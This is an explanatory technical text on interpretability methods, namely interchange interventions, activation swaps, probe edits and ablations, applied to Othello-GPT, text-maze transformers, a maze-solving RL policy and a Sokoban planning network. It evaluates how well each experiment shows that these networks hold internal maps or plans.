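*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) tests whether a cell's direction is specific to one set of rules. The researchers trained transformers on pairs of games with the same board but different rules (in one variant, for example, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour). They edited single cells by adding probe directions at all eight layers. Directions learned from one game worked nearly as well on the other game's board as that game's own directions.

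This makes it less likely that the directions only reflect patterns specific to one game. The edits acted on all layers at once, so they don't show which layer uses the cell. Chawla and colleagues note that editing every layer may do more than necessary.

They also trained a network on two versions of Othello with identical rules but different names for the cells. The probe directions for the two versions were almost unrelated, with an average similarity of about 0.03 (1 means identical). A rotation raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions after the same procedure. A single rotation of the whole vector, applied at any layer except the last, made the network predict the other version's corresponding moves almost perfectly. So the network can represent the same board in two coordinate systems, and copying a cell's value between them without the rotation would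 probably fail.

Good predictions and a readable board don't guarantee that the board is the right set of variables. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites a finding by Vafa and colleagues that a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games may accept a next move after one opening but reject it after another, even though both openings lead to the same board. A high-level model whose only variables are the 64 cells and the player to move can't represent that difference. Before editing any cell, a tester can check for this problem by comparing the network's predictions for different move orders that reach the same position.

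Cao and colleagues tested whether a network trained on random games encodes rule violations as well as the board state. Linear probes could distinguish legal from illegal moves and tell apart three kinds of violation, such as playing on an occupied cell. The researchers left for future work whether changing the directions the probes found alters the network's behavior, so the result only suggests another variable to test.

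### Mazes written as text

In a text maze, a cell may have many tokens, or its name may appear before the network has the information needed to compute the cell's value. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) described 4 × 4 grids as walks, such as "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef". Every grid gave its cells new random names, so the network could not learn a fixed place for "ab". If a walk visits a cell four times, the tester has at least four candidate tokens for it, and their positions change from one grid to the next.

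The researchers trained one 12-layer transformer to continue random walks. Probes could read a cell's coordinates from the vector of its name, and accuracy levelled off at layer 8. To test when the network no longer needed the direction words, they set the vectors of all past direction tokens to zero at the input to a chosen layer. On loops of 4 to 12 steps, performance was near zero when they did this in early layers and 100% at layer 8 or later. By layer 8, the other tokens evidently held all the direction information the task required.

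Two other networks learned to find shortest paths. The first was trained on walks that visit every cell exactly once and reached 100% accuracy. The second started from the first and was trained further on random walks, reaching more than 97%. When the researchers removed the direction tokens from these networks, performance recovered only gradually with depth, and both networks depended on the tokens in all 12 layers. Baumgartner and colleagues suggest that the networks keep recomputing positions from the steps of the walk instead of building a stable map.

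If that is right, copying the vectors of a cell's name at any one layer would miss part of the information. But the test inserts zeros rather than values from a real walk, and the direction tokens might themselves hold pieces of a map. The researchers say they have not explained how the shortest-path networks work, so a stable map may be absent, but the experiment doesn't prove it.

Even the network with the clear map doesn't always use it. Its accuracy was 100% after two or three steps, fell to 71% after about 11, and rose above 96% beyond 30. At first it tended to reverse the last step, which is always a legal move. A tester should therefore use long walks, or the swap may test this shortcut instead of the map. In layers 11 and 12, the vectors no longer formed a grid but clustered by the moves available in each cell, with all the central cells in a single cluster. Swaps at layers 7 and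 12 would therefore test different variables, even if they used the same token.

A list of connections, such as "ab–cd, cd–ef", raises another difficulty for networks that read only from left to right. Each cell appears once for every open side, and an early mention can't reflect connections listed later. If the prompt names the goal after the list, the distances to that goal can exist only at the goal's token or later ones, perhaps all in one vector, as in Othello-GPT. If the goal comes first, the last mention of a cell is a better place to look for its distance than the first, but it still can't reflect any connections that follow it.

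*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* proposes that, for graphs, each node's token stores the nodes reachable from it. If cells are stored the same way, a tester still has to choose which mention of a cell to swap when the prompt mentions it more than once. Comparing swaps at the last mention, at all mentions and at the final token of the prompt would show whether the choice matters.

### Tokens that hold more than their own cell

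Leela's input repeats some information about the whole board, such as castling rights, in the token for each of the 64 squares. Swapping one square between games with different castling rights would make that square inconsistent with the other 63, so it is better to choose games where these details match.

A single vector can also hold information that isn't about any cell. Karvonen found a direction that represents the players' skill and changed how well the networks played by adding or subtracting it. Chawla and colleagues found a part of the middle layers that represents which game's rules apply. Changing it made the network apply the other game's rules to a sequence that fits both. Copying a whole vector in these networks may therefore change the skill level or the rules along with the board.

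It is harder to say whether a transformer reserves one cell's token for information about the whole board. The Leela patches show that a square can hold information from elsewhere, but the important squares depend on the winning line. Jenner and colleagues did not look for a square that plays the same role in every game. The average drop of 0.55 among the other squares does not rule out such a square, because they selected the square with the largest effect separately on each board, and the average doesn't show whether it was usually the same one.

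Some heads in Othello-GPT attend mainly to the first move of the game. The first token can't read from later ones, so its vector can't serve as a shared store of the current board. Hazineh and colleagues found these heads mainly in the last two layers, where editing the model's representation of the board no longer changed its predictions.

A tester can look for tokens with a wider role by choosing pairs of mazes in which one cell has the same contents and value but the goal or the distant walls differ. If the network has a separate variable for each cell, swapping that cell's token between the two mazes should not change the move. If the move does change, the token holds something besides its own cell's value. Repeating the test with the goal and walls in many places would show whether the token's role is fixed or, as in Leela, depends on the route.

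## Swapping a whole map

Once a tester knows which activations are supposed to carry the map, the simplest interchange intervention copies all of them at once:

1. Choose a base and a source with the same walls but different goals, and check that the network solves both. Put the two travellers on different cells, so that the source's own move differs from the predicted one.
2. Run the network on the source and record every channel or subspace in the alignment, at one layer and, in a recurrent network, at one iteration.
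3. Run the network on the base and overwrite the same activations with the recorded ones. Leave everything else alone, including the activations that carry the traveller's position.
4. Give the high-level model the source's map and the base's traveller, work out its move, and compare that with the network's move.
5. Repeat the swap with a control source that has the same map as the base. The move should not change.

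In the eight-cell ring, the base has its goal at cell 3 and its traveller on cell 0, where it steps right. Suppose the source has its goal at cell 6 and its traveller on cell 5, where it steps left. The copied map should make the base's traveller step down. If it still steps right, the swap had no effect on the decision. If it steps left, the tester has probably copied the source's decision. (A network that stores only the goal's position would also step down.)

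The control source must differ from the base, because copying activations from an identical run changes nothing. A finished value map depends only on the walls and the goal, so the tester can keep those fixed and move the traveller. If the swap changes the network's chosen move, the copied activations must hold something besides the map, such as a mark for the traveller. Copying an equal number of activations from outside the alignment also helps, because it shows how much any swap of that size disturbs the network.

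### Why copying a whole layer proves little

In a plain feedforward network, each layer takes input only from the layer before it. If the tester copies an entire layer from the source run, all later layers do what they did in that run, and the network outputs the source's move. This happens regardless of the network's algorithm, even if the layer holds only a blurred copy of the maze image. If both travellers stand on the same cell, the high-level model also predicts the source's move, so the swap gets a perfect score without testing anything.

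The same copy fails when the travellers are on different cells. In the ring example, the network steps left when the predicted step is down. The tester also copied the traveller's position from the source, so this failure isn't evidence against a map. The test is informative only if the traveller's position reaches the output from activations that the tester didn't change.

Copying the whole state of a recurrent network is less trivial if the network rereads the maze at every iteration. Two of the versions that Bansal and colleagues tested did this, but they then recovered from the swap.

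The researchers who studied the maze-solving mouse had to answer a similar objection. In their original post, also called *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, they recorded a layer's activations with the goal (a piece of cheese) in the maze and again without it. When they subtracted the difference from the network's activations, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese. On the input that supplied the difference, this has to work:

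with cheese − (with cheese − without cheese) = without cheese.

When the mouse is at its starting position, the subtraction is the same as copying the whole layer from a maze without cheese. The result is informative because the researchers used the difference computed there at every other position, where the two operations are no longer equivalent. Adding random numbers of similar size made the mouse's moves incoherent, so the effect wasn't just general damage. The difference also worked in a second maze with its cheese in the same place, which suggests that it encoded the cheese's position rather than the layout of the walls.

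### Maps from mazes with other walls

A copied map doesn't quite fit the base even when the walls are identical, because the goals are in different places. In the ring, the source map has a 3 at cell 3, where the base has its goal, and a 0 at cell 6, where the base has no goal. Every other entry still obeys the rule of value iteration, since it is one more than the smallest value among its open neighbours.

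A source with unrelated walls causes far more conflicts. The mazes in the mouse experiments have no loops. According to *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* (2023), a later post on the same network, squares with two even coordinates are always open and squares with two odd coordinates are always walls. In a 25 × 25 maze, that leaves 312 squares that can be either open or walls, and 168 of them must be open to connect the maze without making a loop. Two unrelated mazes will therefore differ at roughly 150 squares.

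A copied distance map then has no values for some cells that are open in the base, and it includes distances along routes that run through the base's walls. If all the traveller's open neighbours are walls in the source, the high-level model makes no prediction. If it does make a prediction and the network's output differs from it, the reason may be that no maze could have produced this combination of walls and distances.

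Using a map from a maze with different walls can still be useful, because it helps distinguish a map from a stored goal position. It is better to change one wall and recompute the distances, as in the ring with a wall at cell 2, than to take the map from an unrelated maze.

### The eleven goal channels

The mouse network is one of the maze solvers that Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), with the cheese always in or near the top-right corner. For the version that later researchers studied most, the cheese was somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares during training. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner.

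*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* examines a layer with 128 channels and 32,768 activations, about halfway through this network. The researchers found the eleven goal channels by moving the cheese and looking for activations that moved with it. Channel 55, for example, is positive around the cheese and negative elsewhere.

They hypothesized that these channels affect the mouse's moves only through the position of the cheese. Their swaps changed the mouse's most likely move in 40% of cases when the source's cheese was in a different place and in 11% when it was in the same place. The source generally had different walls too. They measured the move at the decision square, where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner separate.

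If the hypothesis were exactly right, the second figure would be zero. The other content could be the walls. It could also be the mouse's position, since the post describes recording the channels once in the source and reusing them for every mouse position in the base. A control source with the same walls and cheese but a different mouse position would show how much the mouse's position contributes.

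If the channels held a value map, copying them from an unrelated maze with the cheese in the same place would often change the mouse's direction, because the two mazes have very different distances. The 11% therefore suggests that the channels work more like a marker for the cheese than a map of distances along the corridors. This evidence is limited, because channels that the researchers left alone may have preserved the original move.

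A second experiment adds the control with other channels. In 30 mazes, the researchers measured how much the swap changed the probabilities of the mouse's moves, averaged over all open squares:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven goal channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven randomly chosen others | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the goal channels have a larger effect when the cheese's position can change. But about 70% of their effect remains when the position is the same, which the hypothesis doesn't explain. The researchers expected stronger results, and suggested they had picked channels with an unusually strong influence on the mouse overall. They also pointed out that the average can't distinguish many tiny changes from a few large ones at important squares. Most squares in a maze are corridors, where the mouse has little to decide.

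### Why 40% could be high or low

Moving the goal doesn't always change the correct step. In the ring, when the traveller is on cell 0 and the base's goal is cell 3, the other goals that have a single correct step are 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7. Three of these five require a different step from the base's, so a perfect swap would change the move only 60% of the time.

Without the corresponding figure for the mouse's mazes, the 40% fits very different results. Three possibilities for 100 swaps are:

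| Changes predicted | Changes observed | Observed changes that match the prediction | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 40 | 40 | 95% |
| 45 | 40 | 20 | 55% |
| 80 | 40 | 40 | 60% |

In the second case, 25 moves stay the same when they should change, and 20 change when they should stay the same. In general, if the hypothesis predicts that a share *p* of the swaps will change the move, the interchange accuracy is at most 1 − |*p* − 0.4|.

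Working out *p* takes care because this network doesn't always go to the cheese. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of mazes that had a decision square and cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 squares. In the researchers' examples of swaps, copying channels from a source with the cheese near the corner sent the mouse to that position. When the source's cheese was far from the corner, the mouse usually ignored it and went to the corner. If the high-level model always goes to the cheese, that result would count as a failed swap, even though the mouse often treats real cheese the same way.

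The tester can avoid this problem by moving the real cheese in the base maze to the source's position and running the unaltered network. The network's move at the decision square is then the prediction. Doing this for all 200 mazes would give *p* and show which changed moves were correct.

### Setting the goal by hand

The same researchers also redirected the mouse without a source maze. They set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5 at the position corresponding to a target square, and left the other 32,767 activations in the layer unchanged. In another version, they set one activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0.

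To score these edits, they calculated the probability that the mouse takes each correct step on the shortest path to the target. The score is the geometric mean of these probabilities:

(*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p<sub>t</sub>*)<sup>1/*t*</sup>,

where *t* is the number of steps. Taking the root makes short and long paths comparable. For this experiment they removed the real cheese and tried every open square as the target. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 for the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 for the edit to all eleven channels.

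On a path of ten steps, a score of 0.695 gives about twice the chance of walking straight to the target as a score of 0.647 (2.6% versus 1.3%).

Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. The researchers conclude that the network also tracks the cheese outside the eleven channels. If so, the swaps left some trace of the base's cheese, which may have kept the 40% from being higher. But the hand-set numbers may also be poor imitations of the pattern real cheese produces.

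Hand-set values also show what the network can respond to, while an interchange intervention tests the values it normally uses. The researchers tried different strengths on one maze and kept those that redirected the mouse best. Suppose real cheese produces a value of 1 in some channel, and later layers respond only to values above 3. Setting the channel to 5.5 would redirect the mouse, but a swap would do nothing because the channel has no influence in ordinary runs.

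If there is real cheese, the edit to channel 55 also leaves the activations for it in place, so the mouse has two possible targets. A complete swap would replace the old target. When the researchers also set the rest of channel 55 to a constant, the mouse was slightly less attracted to the real cheese.

A reader of the post asked why the researchers described channel 55 as part of the network's motivation to seek cheese, when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. One of the researchers replied that changing where the network locates the cheese is part of changing what attracts it. The edits and swaps can't distinguish between these descriptions, because under both the mouse should go to the location the channel indicates.

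### Earlier and later layers of the same network

Later work helps explain why the middle of this network is a sensible place for the swap. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) plotted the activations of the network's early layers. The channels in the first layer respond to walls, paths and corners. In the next layer they examined, some channels pick out the mouse, but they found none that responds only to the cheese. They also mapped which parts of the image most affect the mouse's moves, but did not swap any activations.

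The last convolutional layer seems to hold recommendations instead of a map. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* finds that a high total means "go up" in channel 121 and "go right" in channel 73. High values in channel 121 occur only around the mouse. Copying such channels would transfer a decision from the source, even if the tester changed nothing else in the layer.

The post sets channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up is usually wrong. This raised the share of mazes in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%. So removing a channel that the network uses can improve its results if the channel steers the mouse the wrong way in the mazes chosen for the test.

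Setting 16 important channels to zero changed many move probabilities in one maze, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese. According to the post, this test is unreliable because some of the channels never come near zero in normal runs. Channel 7, for example, ranges from about 20 to 55.

### Removing the plan from the Sokoban network

The ablation in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* is more careful about unusual values. An ablation removes information instead of replacing it with information from another input. Because the researchers recomputed the zeroed channels from the previous observation, the channels held values closer to those of normal runs, but had lost anything they remembered from earlier moves. On levels of medium difficulty, the ablation lowered the share of puzzles solved:

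| Channels removed | Number | Fall in the solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| Random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

Randomly selecting 37 of the 59 path channels makes the comparison fair, since removing all 59 could do more damage simply by removing more channels. With equal numbers removed, the path channels still matter about four times as much as the others. The network has several path channels for each direction, but the 22 that remained could not make up for the loss of the other 37.

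The ablation shows that the network needs the path channels to solve many puzzles. A whole-map swap tests whether a different map leads to the predicted move, so it does not show how well the network would do without a map. For example, a maze solver might follow its map when it has one and otherwise walk straight towards the goal. In mazes with few walls, removing the map would hardly affect its success, but swapping the map would still redirect it.

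But the ablation doesn't show what the channels contain. The solve rate would also fall if the channels stored the order in which to push the boxes, or which routes had already failed. A swap can distinguish these possibilities because each would lead to a different move after the same replacement. It also tests a single decision, whereas the solve rate depends on all the decisions in a puzzle.

The Sokoban researchers made some predictions of this kind with hand-set values. In 10,000 situations, they edited channels according to each channel's label to try to make the agent take a different move, which they chose. Editing the box and agent channels worked in 88.1% of cases, while editing the agent channels alone worked in 53.2%. The paper attributes the lower rate to the agent channels having no influence while the agent is pushing a box.

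In one level, the researchers also wrote two unfinished routes for the same box into the network's starting state, one 13 steps long and the other 7. When both routes stopped two squares before the target, the network completed both and chose the longer one. When the longer route stopped three squares before the target, the network chose the shorter one. This supports their prediction that the network favours the route closest to completion, not the shortest one. The solve rates after the ablation could not have shown this preference.

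A true whole-plan swap in this network would use two levels, a source and a base, with the same walls, boxes and agent position but different targets. The tester would copy the 59 path channels from the source into the base and leave the target and next-move channels unchanged. The high-level model predicts that the agent will start pushing a box along the source's route. The network receives the base's board again at every tick, so the base's targets will start new routes that compete with the copied plan. The tester should therefore choose levels where the two plans require different first moves, and read the move as soon as the copied plan has had time to reach the output.

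## Changing one cell or a group of cells

A whole-map swap can redirect a traveller without showing which entries were responsible or how the entries depend on one another. Swapping one cell, or a chosen group of cells, can show both:

1. Use the high-level model to predict the result of every single-cell swap. Pick some cells where it predicts a different move or a different value next door, and some where it predicts no change.
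2. Copy the cell's entire entry from a source with the same walls. In a convolutional network, that means every channel that repeats the entry, each at its corrected position.
3. Decode the map straight after the swap. If other cells have changed too, their entries overlap with this one and the alignment needs fixing.
4. Read the move, let the network update once, and decode the map again. Compare it with the prediction cell by cell, starting with the neighbours of the altered cell.
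5. Repeat with pairs of cells, then with segments of a path, then with larger regions.

Swapping cells where the model predicts no change tests for general damage. If these swaps also change the move, the network may be reacting to any disturbance.

### What pairs and segments add

Value iteration uses only the smallest value among a cell's neighbours, so a low value spreads on its own but a high value may not. In the eight-cell ring with the goal at cell 3, cell 7 holds 4 because both of its neighbours, cells 0 and 6, hold 3. Suppose the tester raises cell 0 to 4, using a source with its goal at cell 4, or raises cell 6 to 4, using a source with its goal at cell 2:

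| Swap | Map at once (cells 0 to 7) | Map after one sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 0 | 4, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Cell 6 | 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 4, 4 | 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Cells 0 and 6 | 4, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 4, 4 | 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 |

When either cell is swapped alone, the swapped value disappears without affecting any neighbour, but swapping both raises cell 7 to 5. If cell 7 depended only on cell 0, the network would produce the same finished map in this maze, but swapping cell 0 alone would raise cell 7 to 5. None of the three swaps changes the move of a traveller on cell 0, so a tester who looks only at the move can't tell the two networks apart.

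A 30 × 30 grid has 404,550 pairs of cells, so the tester has to choose which pairs to change. Changing two neighbours of the same cell tests the update rule, as in the ring. Changing the two cells that the traveller is choosing between tests the decision. Two cells that are far apart should not interact within one sweep, so an interaction between them can reveal hidden product terms.

Copied segments of a path last longer than single copied cells. A single copied cell loses its value in the next sweep. If the tester instead copies nine consecutive cells of a corridor that include neither maze's goal, the entries inside the segment still agree with one another. Conflicts start at the two ends and move inward one cell per sweep, so the middle cell keeps its copied value for at least four sweeps. Copying a segment also creates fewer off-distribution states than copying the same number of scattered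 cells, each of which may conflict with all its neighbours.

### Three ways to change an entry

Copying a value from a source run is only one way to change a cell. The tester can also add a direction that a probe has learned, or set the entry to a chosen number:

| Edit | New entry | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Copy from a source | A value from a real run | The network uses values that it produces itself |
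| Add a probe direction | The old entry plus a fixed push | Pushing the entry this way changes behaviour |
| Set by hand | A number the tester picks | The network can respond to that number |

When the tester adds a direction, the result depends on what was there before. The same push may be too weak for one cell and push another beyond its normal range. Taufeeque and colleagues avoid this by setting the probe's reading to a target. If **h** holds the activations at a position, **p** is the probe's direction and *α* is the target, the edit is

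new **h** = **h** + max(0, *α* − **h** · **p**) **p** / |**p**|<sup>2</sup>.

They raise any reading below *α* to *α* and leave higher readings unchanged. They also set the readings for the other possible directions to zero. They report needing this method to see effects on hard Sokoban levels. The target *α* still has to suit the network, because high values made the agent act randomly and low values had no effect.

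In the published Sokoban experiments on single cells and small groups, researchers add directions or set values by hand, but some of these experiments test predictions that swapping the whole map can't test.

### Steering an agent along the longer route

The route-steering experiments by Bush and colleagues used two kinds of level. In the first, the agent can reach the region with the boxes and targets by a short or a long route. In the second, three boxes stand next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth box to its target by a short or a long route. The researchers designed 25 levels of each kind and made eight versions of each level by rotation and reflection, for 200 levels per kind. Without edits, the agent takes the short route.

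The researchers added the probe's "never" direction at every position along the short route. They also added one arrow, the direction for a planned move, at the start of the long route. For agent paths, the arrow went on the first square of the long path, and for box routes, on the box's own square. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a baseline, they repeated the experiment with random directions of similar length. The table gives the average success rate over five probes, with the standard deviation:

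| Layer edited | Agent path, trained | Agent path, random | Box route, trained | Box route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% ± 0.5 | 33.7% ± 32.7 | 56.2% ± 1.4 | 31.5% ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1% ± 1.9 | 29.8% ± 36.8 | 72.7% ± 1.1 | 30.9% ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8% ± 0.0 | 27.8% ± 37.9 | 80.6% ± 2.4 | 4.1% ± 5.4 |

The trained directions do better in every layer, but the random ones work surprisingly often. For agent paths in layer 3, the spread is so wide that at least one of the five random probes must have succeeded in more than 60% of levels. Random directions probably work this often because the levels offer only two routes. Any edit that disrupts the short route leaves the agent with the long one, regardless of what the edit represents in the network. The results for box routes in layer 3 are the most convincing, since random directions almost never worked there.

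These are group edits, because they change every square of the short route and one square of the long route together. Success shows that the combination steers the agent, but it doesn't show that each "never" was necessary or that the arrow alone would have been enough. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the plan decoded four steps later follows the long route, although they had written only its first arrow, so the network must have filled in the rest.

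### Fewer squares, down to one

In an appendix, Bush and colleagues varied the number of arrows on the long route from none to three, along with the strength of the edit. Extra arrows helped when the edit was weak and hurt when it was strong. They suggest that several weak pushes reinforce one another, while several strong ones take the activations too far from anything the network normally produces. A tester who moves from single cells to groups at a fixed strength could therefore see success fall even if the network stores every cell separately. Copying real values avoids having to choose a strength, but the combination may still be unusual.

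The researchers also removed the "never" edits, so when they used a single arrow, they edited only one square. Success fell for both kinds of level, but much more for agent paths than for box routes. They infer that the network plans the agent's path mainly by avoiding squares marked "never", and plans box routes in some other way. The placement of the arrows could also explain the difference. In the box levels, the arrow is on the box and directly concerns its next push, whereas in the agent levels it is on a square that the agent may not have reached yet.

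Another set of 200 levels comes closer to the test of single cells and pairs. In each level, a corridor has a target at its entrance and a box beside that target. A second box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The agent makes this mistake in all 200 levels when it must act immediately, but it solves most of them when it must first stand still for a few steps.

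Bush and colleagues tried three edits, each of which they repeated until the agent moved the first box:

- An arrow on the target square, for the agent stepping into the corridor.
- An arrow on the box's square, for pushing the box out of the way.
- Both arrows together.

These edits let the agent solve levels that it always failed without the edit or extra time. This is stronger evidence than a choice between two routes, because the agent has to solve the whole level. The arrow on the target square also tests a connection between neighbouring squares, because it changes where the agent pushes the box on the next square even though it contains no information about that box.

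The effect depended on the layer. In layer 2, the agent's arrow worked very well, while the box's arrow did no better than a random direction. In layer 3, the box's arrow worked much better than the agent's. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between planned moves in layer 2 or on the way to layer 3. If so, writing the agent's arrow into layer 3 would be too late to affect that check.

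A true interchange intervention would be easy to set up here. The source could be the same level after the agent has stood still for five steps, since by then its plan often includes entering the corridor. The walls, boxes and agent are in the same places, so the tester could copy only the target square's entry into a run without the five extra steps. The copied value would be one the network computed itself, and the high-level model predicts that the agent will push the box aside.

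### Writing directly into the channels

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, the researchers compared the success rates of their hand-set edits, which were meant to make the agent take a different move, with earlier scores for edits based on probes:

| What the edit changes | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-move channels, pooled over the board | 99.7% ± 0.2 |
| Next-move channels at the agent's position | 98.9% ± 0.4 |
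| Box and agent channels together | 88.1% ± 1.9 |
| Box channels | 86.3% ± 2.1 |
| Box directions found by a probe | 82.5% ± 2.5 |
| Agent channels | 53.2% ± 2.1 |
| Agent directions found by a probe | 20.7% ± 0.7 |

The top two scores are weak evidence about planning, because these channels hold the finished decision. The box channels do only slightly better than the box probe, and the ranges overlap. The channels do much better than the probe for the agent's own moves. The researchers attribute the low agent score to agent channels having no influence during a box push. This could explain why the agent channels score below the box channels, but not why the agent probe scores lower still, since the same restriction should apply to the probe.

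The probe scores come from Taufeeque and colleagues, who call them best-case scores. For each situation, they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked. When each direction is counted separately, the average success rate was 49.3% for the box probe and 7.1% for the agent probe. Three independent attempts at those rates would succeed at least once in about 87% and 20% of cases, so the best-case rule accounts for much of the apparent success. The channel scores seem to follow the same rule, but they come from a different set of levels, apparently of medium difficulty, whereas the probe tests used hard ones.

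Interchange accuracy would count each direction separately, because the high-level model makes a prediction for each. However, some failures may reflect a mistake in the high-level model. Taufeeque and colleagues introduced the best-case score because edits often had no effect when they would have pushed a box somewhere it could never leave. If the high-level model included a check for such dead ends, it would predict this, and these edits would count as successes.

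In the same experiments, Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square of the box, target or agent. When they stopped editing, the network usually dropped a poor plan and formed a better one. For example, in a nearly empty level, the agent followed their directions for four steps and then switched to a shorter path. They suspect that the entries for other squares still contained the old plan and contradicted the edited entry. Copying the whole segment of a route would remove that contradiction, so comparing the results with those from copying only the current square would test their explanation.

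### Following one entry into the next

The kernels that extend a plan give the high-level model a rule for each cell. When a box channel for "right" is active at one square, a forward kernel activates the square to its right, because that is where the box will be after the push. A backward kernel activates the square to its left, because a box could arrive from there. Planned routes therefore grow forward from boxes and backward from targets until they meet. Other kernels handle turns by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. These kernels are weaker, so the plan tends to continue straight until something blocks it.

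When a plan runs into a wall, a negative value appears in that plan's channel. According to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, the same kernels then carry this value back along the route, erasing the route step by step until another can take over. The researchers call this backtracking.

The researchers first tested this on a 20 × 20 level. The search from the target reaches a junction, continues straight up, hits a wall, turns and hits another wall. Normally, a negative value then travels back and weakens the plan at the junction, and the search takes the other branch. When they replaced the negative values near the second wall with positive ones of the same size, the plan stayed in place and ran straight through the wall.

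For a larger test, they searched 512 levels for moments when a planned move lost more than half its activation in a single step, just after a neighbouring square had gone negative. They made the neighbour's value positive and counted a success if the planned move no longer weakened. This happened in 85.1% ± 5.0 of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% ± 3.3 for short-term ones. The researchers attribute the lower figure to the fact that negative values in the short-term channels also help choose between competing moves and avoid dead ends. They expect a better score if such cases are filtered out, but they don't report doing so.

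This test meets two requirements of the cell-level procedure because it changes particular entries and measures a neighbour's next value as well as the agent's move. Its weakness is that making a negative value positive has two effects. Suppose the entry at the wall is −0.6 and the kernel multiplies it by 0.5 before adding it to the next square. The wall then lowers that square's value by 0.3. Changing the entry to +0.6 removes this reduction and also adds 0.3, which could sustain the plan even if something else had been weakening it. Setting the entry to zero would remove only the reduction. Copying the entry from a level without the wall would be better still.

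Even so, a whole-map swap could not have provided this evidence. It copies the entries for both the wall and its neighbour from the same source run, where they already fit together. If the neighbour's entry is weak afterwards, the copied wall entry may have weakened it, or it may already have been weak when it was copied. Changing only the wall's entry separates these explanations, because the neighbour's entry starts with its value from the base run.

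### When two plans compete

A box can follow only one route at a time, so the network has to choose between routes. Short-term channels for different directions suppress one another at the same square, and a route that is slightly stronger early on can suppress the other completely. To test this, the researchers built a level with two equally good routes and set the kernel weights between the "down" and "right" box channels to zero. Both routes then stayed active. This test changes the rule for updating the map instead of a single entry in it, so it shows that the network needs these connections to choose. Weakening the stronger route at one square and checking whether the other route takes over would test the same rule with its weights intact.

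*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes a test with two planted routes, a 7-step route and an unfinished 13-step route. When both were equally close to the target, the network chose the longer route, but removing one square from that route made it choose the shorter one. The researchers explain that the longer route won because it arrived with a stronger activation, as the kernels for straight lines are stronger than those for turns. They say the network usually prefers short routes because a plan grows by one square per convolution, so a short route normally connects first and then suppresses the other.

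This group edit used hand-chosen values and was tested in only one level. That level's layout may have favoured the longer route for reasons other than the route's final squares. Repeating the test in mirrored levels, and with the long route on the side that the kernels favour less, would help show whether it did. Swapping two finished plans could not test the explanation, because neither route could grow any further.

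### Does the network have a value function?

The researchers argue that the path channels resemble a Q function, which estimates the total future reward for taking a given action in a given state. Targets produce positive activation and obstacles produce negative activation. Both kinds of activation spread along routes, and the stronger plan usually wins. The backtracking test supports the claim about obstacles, since negative activation at one square changes the plan at the next.

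The researchers concede that the activations differ from a proper Q function in two ways. First, the activations don't reflect the training penalty of 0.1 per step, which reduces the reward for a 13-step route by at least 0.6 more than for a 7-step one. A proper Q function would give the shorter route a higher value even when both are nearly complete, but in the planted test the network chose the longer one. Second, plans to push a box down reinforce themselves more strongly than competing plans to push it right, which can settle a tie.

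On very large boards, the activations fade as a route gets longer, which stops the network from completing its plans. Multiplying the weights that update the hidden state by 1.2 reduced the fading and allowed the network to solve larger levels. So the fading seems to be a failure to carry a signal far enough rather than a discount for distance.

Other evidence counts against the idea that the network assigns a value to each route. Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes to predict the network's estimate of its future reward. Probes that read one position at a time explained between 41.0% and 79.2% of the variation, depending on the layer, but they found no sign that these readings were values of different plans. A probe that read the whole board explained at least 97.7%, probably by counting the squares the agent would step on. In a different network, Bush and colleagues removed a wall partway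 through a level to open a shorter route. The agent switched to the new route in three of the five examples they show and kept to the old one in the other two.

It seems safer to call each entry the strength of a planned move, which describes how plans spread and compete without implying that the number measures expected reward. If the entries did measure expected reward, those at a junction should rank complete routes by reward, and copying the entry for one route from a level where that route has a higher expected reward should make the network more likely to choose it. The published edits don't test either prediction.

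### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

The researchers go further and present the network as proof that agentic mesa-optimizers exist, meaning ones that pursue their learned goals by acting in an environment. They cite its planning process and what they call its learned value function. Earlier work described transformers as mesa-optimizers because they solve regression problems internally, but the researchers don't count this as agentic behaviour.

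The evidence for internal planning is strong. The network extends routes, removes bad ones and chooses between competing ones, and edits to each of these steps change the plan in the expected way. The planning doesn't require an agent, since Bush and colleagues' network still formed routes from boxes to targets when there was no agent on the board, although in some levels it later lost them.

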